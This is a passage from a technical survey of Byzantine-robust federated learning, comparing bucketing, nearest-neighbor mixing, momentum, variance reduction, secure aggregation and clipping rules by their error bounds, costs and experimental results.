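$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2\le\kappa\zeta^2+\frac{2LF_0}{T}.$$

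The server still has to pick one of the $T$ models, and it can't see $g_t$. Allouah and colleagues have it return the model from the round with the shortest aggregate $R_t$, and they state the bound

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2\le4\kappa\zeta^2+\frac{4LF_0}{T}.$$

The following example, which isn't from the literature, shows that the constant 4 is too small for this way of choosing. The model has one parameter $\theta$, and there are an even number of honest clients and one attacker. Half of the honest clients have the loss $\frac L2\theta^2+\zeta\theta$ and the other half have $\frac L2\theta^2-\zeta\theta$. The server uses the median, whose coefficient is exactly 1 here because the median of all clients is also a median of the honest ones, so it lies within one standard deviation of their mean.

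Training starts just below $\theta=3\zeta/L$, where the honest gradients are about $2\zeta$ and $4\zeta$. The attacker joins the lower group, so the aggregate is slightly below $2\zeta$ and the model moves to $\zeta/L$. From then on the attacker joins the group with the longer gradient, so every later aggregate is $2\zeta$ or $-2\zeta$ and the model jumps between $\zeta/L$ and $-\zeta/L$. The first aggregate is the shortest, so the server returns the starting model, whose squared gradient is almost $9\zeta^2$.

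Redoing the last step of the proof gives a bound of $9\kappa\zeta^2+6LF_0/T$. The order of the error is unchanged. A server that returns the model from a randomly chosen round gets a better bound, $\kappa\zeta^2+2LF_0/T$, on average.

Mixing affects these bounds only through $\kappa$. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, NNM lowers the lasting term in the published bound from $25\zeta^2$ to $12\zeta^2$ for Krum but raises it from $1.4\zeta^2$ to $2.3\zeta^2$ for the trimmed mean. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, Krum's term falls from $24\zeta^2$ to $0.22\zeta^2$. The term that falls as $1/T$ doesn't contain $\kappa$. With exact gradients, mixing can therefore lower the level at which training stalls, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches that level sooner.

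### Why clients send momentum

Computing an exact gradient takes a pass over all of a client's data, so most clients use small batches. Sampling noise then raises the variance of the honest updates from about $\zeta^2$ to about $\zeta^2+\sigma^2$, and the error in each round can reach $\kappa(\zeta^2+\sigma^2)$.

Longer training doesn't remove the error that attackers add. The noise in honest clients' updates points in a different direction each round and mostly cancels out over time, but attackers can hide a small push in that noise and keep its direction fixed. To counter this, the server has to use information about each client from several rounds, which client momentum provides.

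Write $\alpha=1-\beta$ for the weight that momentum gives to the newest gradient. The noise in different rounds is independent, so its variance in the momentum settles at $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\sigma^2$, which is about 5% of $\sigma^2$ at $\beta=0.9$. Heterogeneity persists from round to round, so it doesn't average out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between two honest momenta is at most about

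$$24\alpha\sigma^2+12\zeta^2$$

once the effect of the first rounds has faded. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts only the first term, by a factor of ten. In their MNIST experiments, momentum alone wasn't enough against ALIE and inner-product manipulation, and the rules also needed bucketing.

Momentum requires a smaller learning rate because it includes gradients from earlier versions of the model, which remain relevant only if the model changes slowly. The learning rate in the theorems therefore depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.9$, it is $1/(80L)$ in the bucketing theorem and about $1/(126L)$ in the NNM theorem, compared with $1/L$ for exact gradients.

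### The theorems for bucketing and NNM

Karimireddy and colleagues prove their theorem for any rule that meets the first definition of robustness, with constant $c$. Bucketing supplies such rules, since it makes $c$ a fixed constant for Krum and the geometric median. On average over the rounds,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2\le O\!\left(c\delta\zeta^2+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF_0}{T}\Big(c\delta+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{LF_0}{T}\right).$$

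The middle term comes from choosing $\alpha$ to balance two errors. With the learning rate proportional to $\alpha$, the initial loss contributes an error of order $LF_0/(\alpha T)$, and noise contributes one of order $\alpha\sigma^2(c\delta+1/n)$. When the two are equal, each matches the middle term up to a constant, which is why the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt T$ with noisy gradients.

Only the first term remains after long training, and it has the same order as the lower bound. The middle term determines how long training takes. With exact averaging and no attackers, it would contain only $1/n$ instead of $c\delta+1/n$, so doubling the number of clients would halve the number of rounds needed. With 5% attackers, the geometric median and buckets of four, the earlier bound gives $c\delta=1.78$. For 100 clients, $c\delta+1/n$ is 179 times $1/n$, so the middle term takes 179 times as many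 rounds to reach a given size. This compares upper bounds, so the real slowdown may be much smaller.

Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem recovers the usual rate of stochastic gradient descent when $\delta=0$, but this depends on the bucket size. Their formula for $s$ makes the buckets larger as attackers get rarer, until one bucket holds everyone and the server computes the plain average. An operator who keeps buckets of two doesn't get this guarantee. In the paper's MNIST experiment with imbalanced data and no attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum, from 80.36% to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median and from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median, but plain averaging reached 98.74%.

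Allouah and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the stochastic heavy-ball method, their name for gradient descent with client momentum. The server returns the model from a random round, and up to a term that vanishes even faster,

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2\le36\kappa\zeta^2+O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF_0}{T}\Big(\kappa+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{LF_0}{T}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ replaces $c\delta$, and NNM reduces it to order $f/n$. Since $\kappa$ also appears in the noise term, mixing can shorten training as well as improve its result. With Krum and one attacker among 1,000 clients, mixing cuts the number of rounds the noise term takes to reach a given size by a factor of about 100. But the constant 36 is pessimistic. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, NNM with Krum has a lasting term of $111\zeta^2$, nine times the published value for exact gradients.

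### What the expectations average over

Both theorems bound an expected value. The NNM theorem averages over the clients' random batches and the server's final choice of a model, and the bucketing theorem also averages over the server's shuffles. If clients use exact gradients, NNM has a guarantee without any averaging, but the bucketing guarantee still depends on the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues therefore consider their NNM guarantee strictly stronger.

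The difference probably matters less for the final model than for a single round. The descent inequality adds up squared errors, so an unlucky shuffle contributes only one of $T$ terms to the average. Attackers benefit from such a shuffle, but they can't tailor their vectors to it if the server draws it after receiving them. The base aggregator's guarantee also limits the error in that round, provided the contaminated groups stay below the share it tolerates. Over hundreds of rounds, good and bad shuffles should mostly even out.

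A bound in expectation over batches doesn't guarantee the result of any single run, and an operator usually trains a large model only once. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that holds for a single run with any chosen probability below 1. It also covers heavy-tailed noise, where extreme gradients are common enough that the variance $\sigma^2$ may be infinite. On CIFAR-10, such noise lowered the accuracy of NNM with the geometric median, Krum or the trimmed mean by 7 to 10 percentage points.

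In their method, each client clips its gradients before adding them to its momentum. The server applies NNM and a robust rule, and then takes a step of fixed length $\eta$ in the resulting direction. No round can move the model further than $\eta$, however large the aggregate is. With this kind of step, progress depends on the length of the gradient instead of its square, so the bound is on the average length:

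$$\tilde O\!\left(\left[(1+\sqrt\kappa)^{\frac1{h-1}}\Big(\frac1n+\sqrt\kappa\Big)\frac1T\right]^{\frac{h-1}{3h-2}}+\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta\right).$$

The proof requires the noise to have finite moments only up to order $h$, which is between 1 and 2, and $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors. For $h=2$, the usual finite-variance case, the vanishing part falls as $T^{-1/4}$, which matches the $1/\sqrt T$ above after squaring. For $h=1.5$ it falls as $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times for $h=2$.

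The lasting error again has the best possible order once NNM makes $\kappa$ proportional to $\delta$. But the vanishing part of the error contains $\sqrt\kappa$ where the bounds in expectation have $\kappa$, so reducing $\kappa$ speeds up training less. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to control the largest deviations, which an expectation averages away.

### When training can reach the optimum

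The lasting term disappears if the honest clients agree more and more as training goes on. Suppose that $\zeta=0$ and the disagreement is at most $B^2\|g_t\|^2$. With exact gradients, the squared aggregation error is then at most $\kappa B^2\|g_t\|^2$, and the descent inequality becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t-1})-\frac{1-\kappa B^2}{2L}\|g_t\|^2 .$$

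If $\kappa B^2<1$, every step lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. The attackers lose influence as the disagreement among honest workers shrinks. This works only if the aggregation rule adapts to that shrinking disagreement. Centered clipping with a fixed radius would still let the attackers displace the aggregate by the same amount.

For noisy gradients, Karimireddy and colleagues require $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$. The lasting term then disappears from their theorem, and the remaining terms grow by a factor of $1/(1-60c\delta B^2)$. The condition is strict. With 5% attackers, the geometric median and buckets of four, $B^2$ must be below 0.0094, so a typical honest gradient must differ from the average by less than 10% of the average's length. With 1% attackers and buckets of 22, the limit rises to 22%.

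If the model stays in a bounded region, an operator can describe the same clients with a smaller $B^2$ and a larger $\zeta^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues use this to argue that the condition is harmless in practice. But a positive $\zeta^2$ brings back the lasting error, so the argument doesn't help an operator who wants the exact optimum.

Overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once, are natural candidates for $\zeta=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues widened the layers of their MNIST network by various factors and trained it with 20 clients, three of them attackers. Wider networks had a smaller $B^2$ and reached a lower training loss. The decline in $B^2$ supports the theory more directly, because wider networks often reach a lower training loss even without attackers. But a decline alone doesn't show that training can reach the optimum, because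 the theorem would need $B^2$ below 0.003 with 15% attackers and updates averaged in pairs before the geometric median.

### Reducing the noise in other ways

Variance reduction removes sampling noise more thoroughly than momentum does. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) introduces Byz-VR-MARINA, in which clients compute exact gradients only in occasional rounds. In the other rounds, each client computes how much its gradient changed between the last two models, using the same batch for both, and adds this change to the previous aggregate. When the model has barely moved, the change is small and so is its noise. The proof can therefore offset the noise against a term proportional to the squared length of the step.

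As a result, the vanishing part of the error falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, but the method needs those occasional passes over all the data. If $\zeta=0$, it can reach any accuracy, as long as the aggregator can handle the share of attackers. It can't remove the error caused by heterogeneity, since the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

Here, bucketing provides an aggregation rule that has a suitable $c$. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) uses it the same way with another variance-reduced method. Its values of $c$ have the same order as those of Karimireddy and colleagues, and for Krum, attackers must make up less than a quarter of the workers. NNM could also provide the rule, because a bound on $\kappa$ implies a bound on $c$.

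Clients can also reduce noise by taking several training steps before they send anything. If a client takes $K$ small steps and sends its average movement per step, the noise variance in its update is about $\sigma^2/K$. The lasting error is then of order

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right),$$

plus an error from the clients' models drifting apart during the local steps, which a small local learning rate keeps down. With local steps too, mixing contributes a smaller $\kappa$, and heterogeneity remains. Unlike momentum, local steps don't require a client to take part in many rounds, which suits systems that sample their clients. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues analyzed local steps together with sampling in their 2024 work.

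### Acceleration and similar losses

Gaucher and colleagues observe that the server's aggregate is simply a gradient with a bounded error:

$$\|R_t-g_t\|^2\le\kappa\zeta^2+\kappa B^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Optimization theory has many results about methods that tolerate such errors, and this inequality lets us apply those results to robust training. The results below assume convex losses and exact gradients, so they don't cover ordinary neural networks trained on small batches. They also assume that the average loss has a smallest curvature $\mu>0$. Let $q=L/\mu$, which is large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

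Under these assumptions, the excess loss of gradient descent shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of $\kappa\zeta^2/(\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$. Accelerated methods, which also use information from earlier steps, need about $\sqrt q$ rounds where gradient descent needs $q$. Gaucher and colleagues show that acceleration doesn't raise the order of the floor but reduces the tolerance for attackers.

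The server can also save rounds by using a proxy loss, for example from a small dataset of its own or from a client it trusts. In each round of the PIGS method, the server corrects the proxy's gradient with the clients' robust aggregate. It then minimizes the corrected proxy on its own, with a penalty for moving far from the current model. The number of rounds depends on $\Delta$, the largest difference in curvature between the honest clients' losses. The table leaves out constant factors, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining excess loss above the floor.

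| Method | Rounds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $q\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\kappa B^2<1$ |
| Accelerated method | $\sqrt q\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\kappa B^2<1/\sqrt q$ |
| PIGS | $(\Delta/\mu)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\kappa\Delta^2/\mu^2<1$ |
| Accelerated method with proxy | $\sqrt{\Delta/\mu}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\kappa<1/q^2$ |

For $q=100$, acceleration cuts the number of rounds roughly tenfold. But with the largest $B^2$ that such losses allow, the tolerated share of attackers falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. Earlier accelerated methods tolerated only about 0.01%.

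Mixing matters more for the accelerated methods because their conditions are stricter. Krum and the medians have coefficients near 1, so they can't meet the condition $\kappa<1/q^2$ on their own when $q$ is large. If attackers are rare enough, they can meet it with NNM, while the trimmed mean and Huber-type clipping can meet it without NNM.

PIGS saves the most rounds when clients hold similar data. If each client has $m$ examples from one common distribution, $\Delta/\mu$ is smaller than $q$ by a factor of up to about $\sqrt m$, apart from logarithms. With 10,000 examples per client, this could cut the number of rounds by a factor of a hundred. But clients whose data come from a common distribution have little need for bucketing or mixing, and when their data differ, $\Delta$ can be as large as $L$.

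Gaucher and colleagues tested these methods by training a logistic regression on MNIST, mostly with Huber-type clipping and no mixing. In a run with 40 honest clients and one attacker using ALIE, gradient descent was much slower than the other methods. PIGS tolerated about as many attackers as gradient descent, and the accelerated methods tolerated fewer. On very heterogeneous data, the accelerated method with a proxy was faster than PIGS, but it failed when attackers made up a much smaller share of the clients.

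## Running the step with many clients, hidden updates or no server

Accelerated methods cut the number of rounds, but the server repeats the pre-aggregation step in every round, so the amount of computation in that step also matters. Bucketing needs very little. NNM compares all pairs of updates, which is slow with many clients and much harder when privacy rules keep the server from seeing the updates.

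### What each step costs the server

The server buckets $n$ updates with $d$ entries each by adding every update to its group's sum, which takes about $dn$ additions. The base aggregator then processes only $n/s$ vectors. Resampling takes $s$ times as many additions and still leaves $n$ vectors. NNM computes $n(n-1)/2$ distances and $n$ averages, so its number of operations grows as $dn^2$.

The table shows billions of operations per round with Krum as the base aggregator, 100 clients and five assumed attackers. The model has 10 million parameters, about the size of a small image-recognition network. Each distance takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per parameter.

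| Step | The step itself | Krum afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 148.5 | 148.5 |
| Bucketing in pairs | 1.0 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Resampling with two copies | 2.0 | 148.5 | 150.5 |
| NNM | 243.5 | 148.5 | 392.0 |

Bucketing 100 vectors in pairs makes Krum about four times faster, because the resulting 50 vectors have about a quarter as many pairs to compare. On a processor that does 100 billion operations per second, 2,000 rounds of aggregation take 13 minutes with bucketing and a little over two hours with NNM.

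Allouah and colleagues argue that NNM requires computation comparable to that of several base aggregators, including Krum. This is true of Krum, but the coordinate-wise median takes only about $dn$ operations and the trimmed mean about $dn\log n$, so with these rules NNM takes up nearly all of the server's time. With 1,000 clients, NNM takes about four minutes per round on the same processor, while bucketing takes a tenth of a second. A server that samples its clients only needs to run NNM or bucketing on the sampled clients.

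NNM also needs all updates in memory at once, which takes 4 GB for 100 clients and 40 GB for 1,000. A server that uses bucketing can draw the groups in secret beforehand, add each update to its group's sum on arrival and then delete the update.

### Finding the neighbors faster

For Krum, the server can avoid most of the extra work without losing accuracy. Krum uses only the distances between mixed vectors, which can be calculated from the inner products of the original updates because the inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products between their members. The server computes the 5,050 inner products once, including each update's product with itself, and derives the distances from them with about two million more multiplications. It then builds only the mixed vector that Krum selects. This takes about 102 billion operations instead of 392 billion, only slightly more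 than Krum without mixing would take by the same method. The method also works for the geometric median, which depends only on distances, but the coordinate-wise rules need all the mixed vectors.

Another shortcut is to add up all updates once and subtract the $f$ farthest ones for each client. With five assumed attackers, this replaces 95 additions per average with five subtractions. But it is unsafe in floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits, so if an attacker sends entries of $10^{10}$, the honest entries are lost to rounding in the total, and subtracting the attacker's vector doesn't recover them.

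Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate neighbor search for larger systems, but their theorem assumes that the server finds the exact neighbors. The proof is easy to adapt. Suppose that each vector the search returns is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as the true neighbor of the same rank. The total squared distance to the chosen vectors then grows by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, and the bound becomes

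$$\kappa'\le\frac{4\left(1+(1+\varepsilon)^2\right)f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is only 10% worse, and Krum's coefficient with 5 attackers among 100 clients rises from 3.09 to 3.41. But many fast search methods rely on random choices and reach their accuracy only with high probability. With such a method, NNM would lose its main theoretical advantage over bucketing, a guarantee that holds for every input. Fast search methods also save the most computation when they look for a few neighbors among many vectors, whereas NNM needs nearly all of the vectors.

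### Hiding updates inside random groups

Clients don't share their data, but their updates can reveal something about it. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In the usual scheme, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random to the server, and the masks cancel in the sum. Masking works only on whole numbers from a finite range, so clients first have to clip and round their updates, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out.

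A server that sees only the sum of all updates can't apply a robust rule. A server that sees the sum of each random group can run bucketing, which needs only those sums. It can't run NNM, because the masks hide the distances between individual updates that NNM needs.

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, turn this idea into a system called SHARE. The server splits the clients into random groups of size $m$, the members of each group mask their updates among themselves, and the server applies a robust rule to the group averages. Each client only has to agree on masks with $m-1$ others instead of $n-1$. The masks also hide attackers' updates, so the server can't check whether a client clipped its update. One attacker can therefore set its group's sum to any value, which the bounds for bucketing already allow for.

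Larger groups hide each update among more clients, but they let each attacker spoil more honest updates. The table shows this trade-off for 60 clients. The third column gives the largest number of attackers that can never contaminate half of the groups. The last column gives the chance that all but one of a group's members drop out of the round, which would leave a single client's update as the group's "sum". It uses a formula from *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) and assumes that each client has a 10% chance of dropping out.

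| Group size | Groups | Attackers tolerated | Chance that a group exposes one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 18% |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 0.045% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | under 0.001% |

SHARE avoids this exposure by requiring more than half of a group's members to stay, but the server then loses any group that falls short. A pair therefore fails if either member drops out, which happens to 19% of pairs.

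In general, the group size must stay below $1/(2\delta)$. This allows groups of at most nine updates with 5% attackers, and at most two with 20%. Using larger groups to hide individual updates reduces accuracy well before that limit. For the geometric median with 5% attackers, increasing the group size from four, which is best for accuracy, to nine raises the factor in the bound from 1.78 to 13.4.

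Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of which flipped their labels. In the main tests, all clients had the same data distribution. Krum and the trimmed mean did well with groups of three and worse with larger groups. The researchers explain this by saying that the trimmed mean tolerates 40 corrupted inputs out of 60, and therefore 13 attackers in groups of three. But no rule can tolerate corruption in more than half of its inputs. With groups of three, 12 attackers contaminate an average of 9.9 of the 20 groups, so the good result probably reflects how mild label flipping is on homogeneous data.

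SHARE can also regroup the same updates several times in a round and average the results, so that fewer honest updates are lost along with an attacker's. But each regrouping gives the server new sums of the same updates. With 60 clients in groups of three, three groupings yield at most 58 independent sums, which is too few to determine all the updates, but four groupings can be enough.

Resampling has this problem in a single pass because it produces $n$ sums of $n$ updates, so bucketing is safer under secure aggregation. Bucketing may still leak over time if clients send momentum, because a client's momentum changes only gradually at $\beta=0.9$ and regrouping clients each round gives the server different sums of nearly the same vectors. Fixed groups would prevent this, but the same honest clients would then share a group with an attacker in every round.

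HeteroSAg, the method from the 2020 work on heterogeneous quantization, also limits what the server learns, by cutting each update into as many segments as there are groups and combining the groups differently for each segment. With 20 groups, the server can recover at most a tenth of the average update of any set of clients. But the number of attackers has to stay below a quarter of the number of groups, so 20 groups tolerate four attackers instead of nine.

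### Running nearest-neighbor mixing on secret shares

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show how a server can run NNM without seeing any client's gradient. Their protocol uses secret sharing. In the simplest case, a client draws a random line for each entry of its gradient, with the entry as the line's value at zero, and gives every other client one point on it. A single point is compatible with every possible value of the entry, but two clients who pool their points can recover the line and therefore the entry. To protect against $z$ clients who pool their points, the client uses a polynomial of degree $z$ instead.

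Each round then has eight steps:

1. Every client rounds its gradient to whole numbers and sends each other client a share. A verification procedure catches clients who hand out inconsistent shares.
2. For every pair of gradients, each client computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds. The result is itself a share of the true squared distance. The clients add common randomness so that these shares reveal nothing else.
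3. The server reconstructs all the distances, with an error-correcting code that repairs up to $f$ false shares, and finds the $n-f$ nearest neighbors of each gradient.
4. The clients add a common random vector, which the server doesn't know, to their shares of all gradients.
5. The server retrieves the sum over one client's neighbors through queries that don't reveal which neighbors it wants. The random vector from step 4 masks this sum.
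6. The server splits the masked sum into shares and sends them back to the clients.
7. The clients remove the mask, so each holds a share of the mixed gradient.
8. After steps 4 to 7 for every client, the clients compute shares of the distances between the mixed gradients. The server reconstructs these distances, runs Krum and asks the clients for their shares of the selected vector only.

Used alone, Krum outputs one client's exact gradient, which is a privacy problem. Earlier private schemes therefore used Multi-Krum, which averages several updates with low Krum scores but has no proven coefficient. Mixing with NNM solves the problem because Krum then returns a combination of $n-f$ gradients. The protocol doesn't work with the trimmed mean, which compares individual entries instead of distances.

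The server still learns the distance between every pair of gradients and every pair of mixtures. These distances determine the arrangement of the gradients up to rotation, reflection and translation, so the server can tell which clients probably hold similar data. The clients also learn whose mixture Krum selected, unless they add another round of private retrieval.

A more serious weakness is that every client knows the masks from step 4. The protocol therefore assumes that no client colludes with the server, which is a strong assumption in a setting where some clients are expected to be malicious. A colluding client could reveal all $n$ mixtures to the server, which knows which gradients each mixture contains and might then be able to solve for individual gradients.

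The protocol requires $n>\max\{3f,\,2(z+f)\}$, so with 5 attackers among 100 clients it protects against up to 44 curious clients. Egger and Bitar state the same bound on the coefficient as for ordinary NNM, but leave the proofs to an extended version. They tested the method on MNIST with 40 clients, including 10 attackers, and a very heterogeneous split (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). The table lists the highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

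| Base aggregator | ALIE | Inner-product manipulation | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Krum with NNM | 86.9% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.1% | 45.5% | 52.8% | 87.1% |
| Multi-Krum with NNM | 86.9% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 89.3% |

The row for Multi-Krum without mixing represents the earlier private schemes, BREA and ByzSecAgg. NNM improves on it mainly under inner-product manipulation and sign flipping. Multi-Krum with NNM does best when the methods are compared by their worst results, although only the version with Krum has a proven coefficient. When a quarter of the clients are malicious, the NNM theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for either rule, so the gains are again empirical.

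Each client's communication grows as $dn^2$, compared with $dn$ for BREA. With 100 clients and 10 million parameters, each client sends on the order of 100 billion values per round, while an ordinary client sends 10 million. Each client also has to compute all 4,950 distances on its own shares, once for the gradients and once for the mixtures. In ordinary NNM, only the server computes distances.

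Egger and Bitar reduce $d$ by having clients send zero-order estimates. All clients use the same few random directions, and each client measures how its loss changes as the model moves along each one, then sends one number per direction. On MNIST, 64 directions replaced 7,840 gradient entries, and the accuracies with NNM stayed within about 5 percentage points of those in the table. To fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, they used only five directions per round. Even $n^2$ copies of five numbers add little overhead, but training ran for 20,000 rounds, and mixing improved Multi-Krum less than it had on MNIST.

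Several servers can also split the work. *PRoVeFL* (2026) compares robust rules in such a system with 10 to 200 clients and finds that adding servers reduces Krum's computing time. Computing time still grows quadratically with the number of clients for Krum and the trimmed mean, but only linearly for a check on each update's length and for FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own data.

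### Mixing between clients without a server

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents MoNNA, a method for clients to train without a server. Each client keeps its own copy of the model, moves it one step along its momentum and sends the result to all the others. The client then combines what it receives by nearest-neighbor averaging (NNA), with its own vector as the center, or pivot.

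Attackers may send nothing, so a client can't wait for every other client. With 26 clients and five attackers, it waits for 20 vectors, discards the five farthest from its own, and averages the other 15 with its own. In general it averages $n-2f$ vectors, whereas NNM averages $n-f$. An attacker could still drive honest clients' vectors apart by sending each client a different vector close to its own. MoNNA prevents this with signed echo broadcast, a protocol that stops a client from sending conflicting messages to different recipients.

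A client computes distances only from its own vector, so its work, apart from sorting, grows as $dn$. With 100 clients and 10 million parameters, the distances take about 3 billion operations. But each client has to send its 40 MB model to 99 others, about 4 GB per round before any overhead from the broadcast protocol.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that with one exchange per round and $n\ge 11f$, the lasting error has the optimal order $\frac fn\zeta^2$. Their method can also tolerate any share of attackers below a fifth, but this takes on the order of $\log n$ exchanges per round and more gradient computations. The constants are much larger than with a server. For 5 attackers among 100 clients, their formula gives a lasting error of about $5{,}500\,\zeta^2$, compared with $111\,\zeta^2$ for NNM with Krum and client momentum. When exactly one client in eleven is an attacker, their formula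 gives about 33 million $\zeta^2$.

In the paper's experiments, MoNNA did far better than these bounds suggest. On CIFAR-10, with 16 clients and three attackers, it nearly matched training without attackers under ALIE, inner-product manipulation, sign flipping and label flipping. The closest rival, a form of centered clipping, fell to 10% accuracy under two of these attacks. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because more than one in eleven clients were attackers and the clients exchanged vectors only once per round. The data was only mildly heterogeneous, with a Dirichlet parameter of 5.

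A server without data has no pivot it can trust. If it picked a client's update at random, it would center the average on an attacker's vector in a fraction $\delta$ of rounds, and in those rounds the attackers could move the result arbitrarily far. NNM avoids this choice by computing an average around every client's update and relying on the base aggregator to handle the averages centered on attackers' updates.

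If the server had one update it could trust as a pivot, no farther from the honest average than a typical honest client's, it could average the $n-f$ updates nearest to that pivot. By the first inequality in the NNM proof, the squared error would be at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}$ times the honest variance. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, this factor is 0.42, compared with 3.09 for NNM with Krum. The server would need no base aggregator, and its computation would grow only as $dn$.

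## Deciding whether another defense makes the step unnecessary

NNM's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, and bucketing lowers the share of attackers that the server can tolerate. Several other rules reportedly perform well on heterogeneous data without either step. Most published tests compare these rules with base aggregators alone, so there is much less evidence on how they compare with the same aggregators after bucketing or NNM.

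### Clipping needs the right radius

Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues combined with bucketing in some of their tests, needs neither groups nor neighbors. Wang and colleagues prove that it can withstand any share of attackers below one half if the server sets the radius in each iteration to

$$\tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\|v-\bar x\|^2+V\right),$$

where $v$ is the current guess, $\bar x$ the honest average and $V$ the variance of the honest updates. The coefficient is then

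$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}} .$$

With 5 attackers among 100 clients, this is 0.35, the same as for the trimmed mean and far below the 3.09 of NNM with Krum. But the server has no access to $\bar x$ or $V$. Huber-type clipping avoids this problem by setting its radius from the updates, and its coefficient is 0.12.

The bias that Wang and colleagues found in clipping grows over the iterations. If a small enough share of attackers all send distant vectors in the same direction, the squared error settles at exactly $\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}V$. With 5% attackers, this moves the aggregate by 24% of the honest standard deviation. But $\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$ equals $\frac{f}{n-2f}$, the lower limit on $\kappa$ for every rule, so another rule can do better on this input but must do at least this badly on some other input.

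In practice, choosing the radius seems to be the bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tested clipping on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients under inner-product manipulation. Accuracy was 11% with two attackers, 36% with three and 42% with four. Bias grows with the number of attackers, so it can't explain why accuracy rose as attackers were added. The attackers multiplied the honest mean by $-3(n-f)/f$, so each vector was longer when there were fewer attackers. A suitable radius makes extra length irrelevant, so an unsuitable radius or too few iterations (Wang and colleagues used ten) is a more likely cause.

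### Dropping updates beyond the radius

Wang and colleagues propose to drop distant updates instead of shortening them. Their truncated-quadratic rule, TQ, repeats the step

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

It has the same theoretical radius and proven coefficient as clipping, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer it. To estimate the radius, the server replaces $\bar x$ with the coordinate-wise median and measures the spread in each coordinate by the median distance from that median. In the MNIST tests, this worked about as well as using the true values.

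A small calculation, not from the literature, shows what dropping gains and loses. Suppose 95 clients are honest and five are attackers. Of the honest clients, 91 send 0 and four with rare data send 1, so the honest average is 0.042. Both rules start from the plain average and use the theoretical radius.

| Attackers send | TQ returns | Error | Clipping returns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1{,}000{,}000$ | 0 | 0.042 | $-0.010$ | 0.052 |
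| $-0.89$ | $-0.046$ | 0.088 | $-0.009$ | 0.051 |

TQ removes the distant attackers completely. But when the attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the rare clients are, TQ keeps the attackers and drops the rare clients, much as NNM does. In this second case, the error also exceeds 0.060, the long-run limit given by the convergence bound in the TQ theorem as stated. It remains within the final coefficient, which includes an extra factor of four.

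The experiments show the same trade-off. With seven attackers among 20 clients on MNIST, clipping beat TQ under the two attacks that stay near the honest updates, 94.3% to 91.5% under ALIE and 96.0% to 94.1% under the mimic attack. Under sign flipping, TQ reached 95.4% and clipping 9.8%. TQ's lowest result across six attacks was 91.5%, while the highest minimum among the other rules was Krum's 65.0%. None of the rules compared used bucketing or NNM.

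### Does pre-aggregation cost more and tolerate less?

Wang and colleagues argue that pre-aggregation adds computation and can lower the breakdown point.

For bucketing, the argument about computation is wrong when the base aggregator is Krum. In the earlier example with 100 clients, pairing makes Krum about four times faster. It then takes slightly fewer operations than ten iterations of TQ (about 40 billion) and the medians for the radius combined. The argument about the breakdown point is right. With 20 clients on MNIST, bucketed rules failed with more than four attackers, as the theory predicts for buckets of two, while the same rules alone tolerated at least six.

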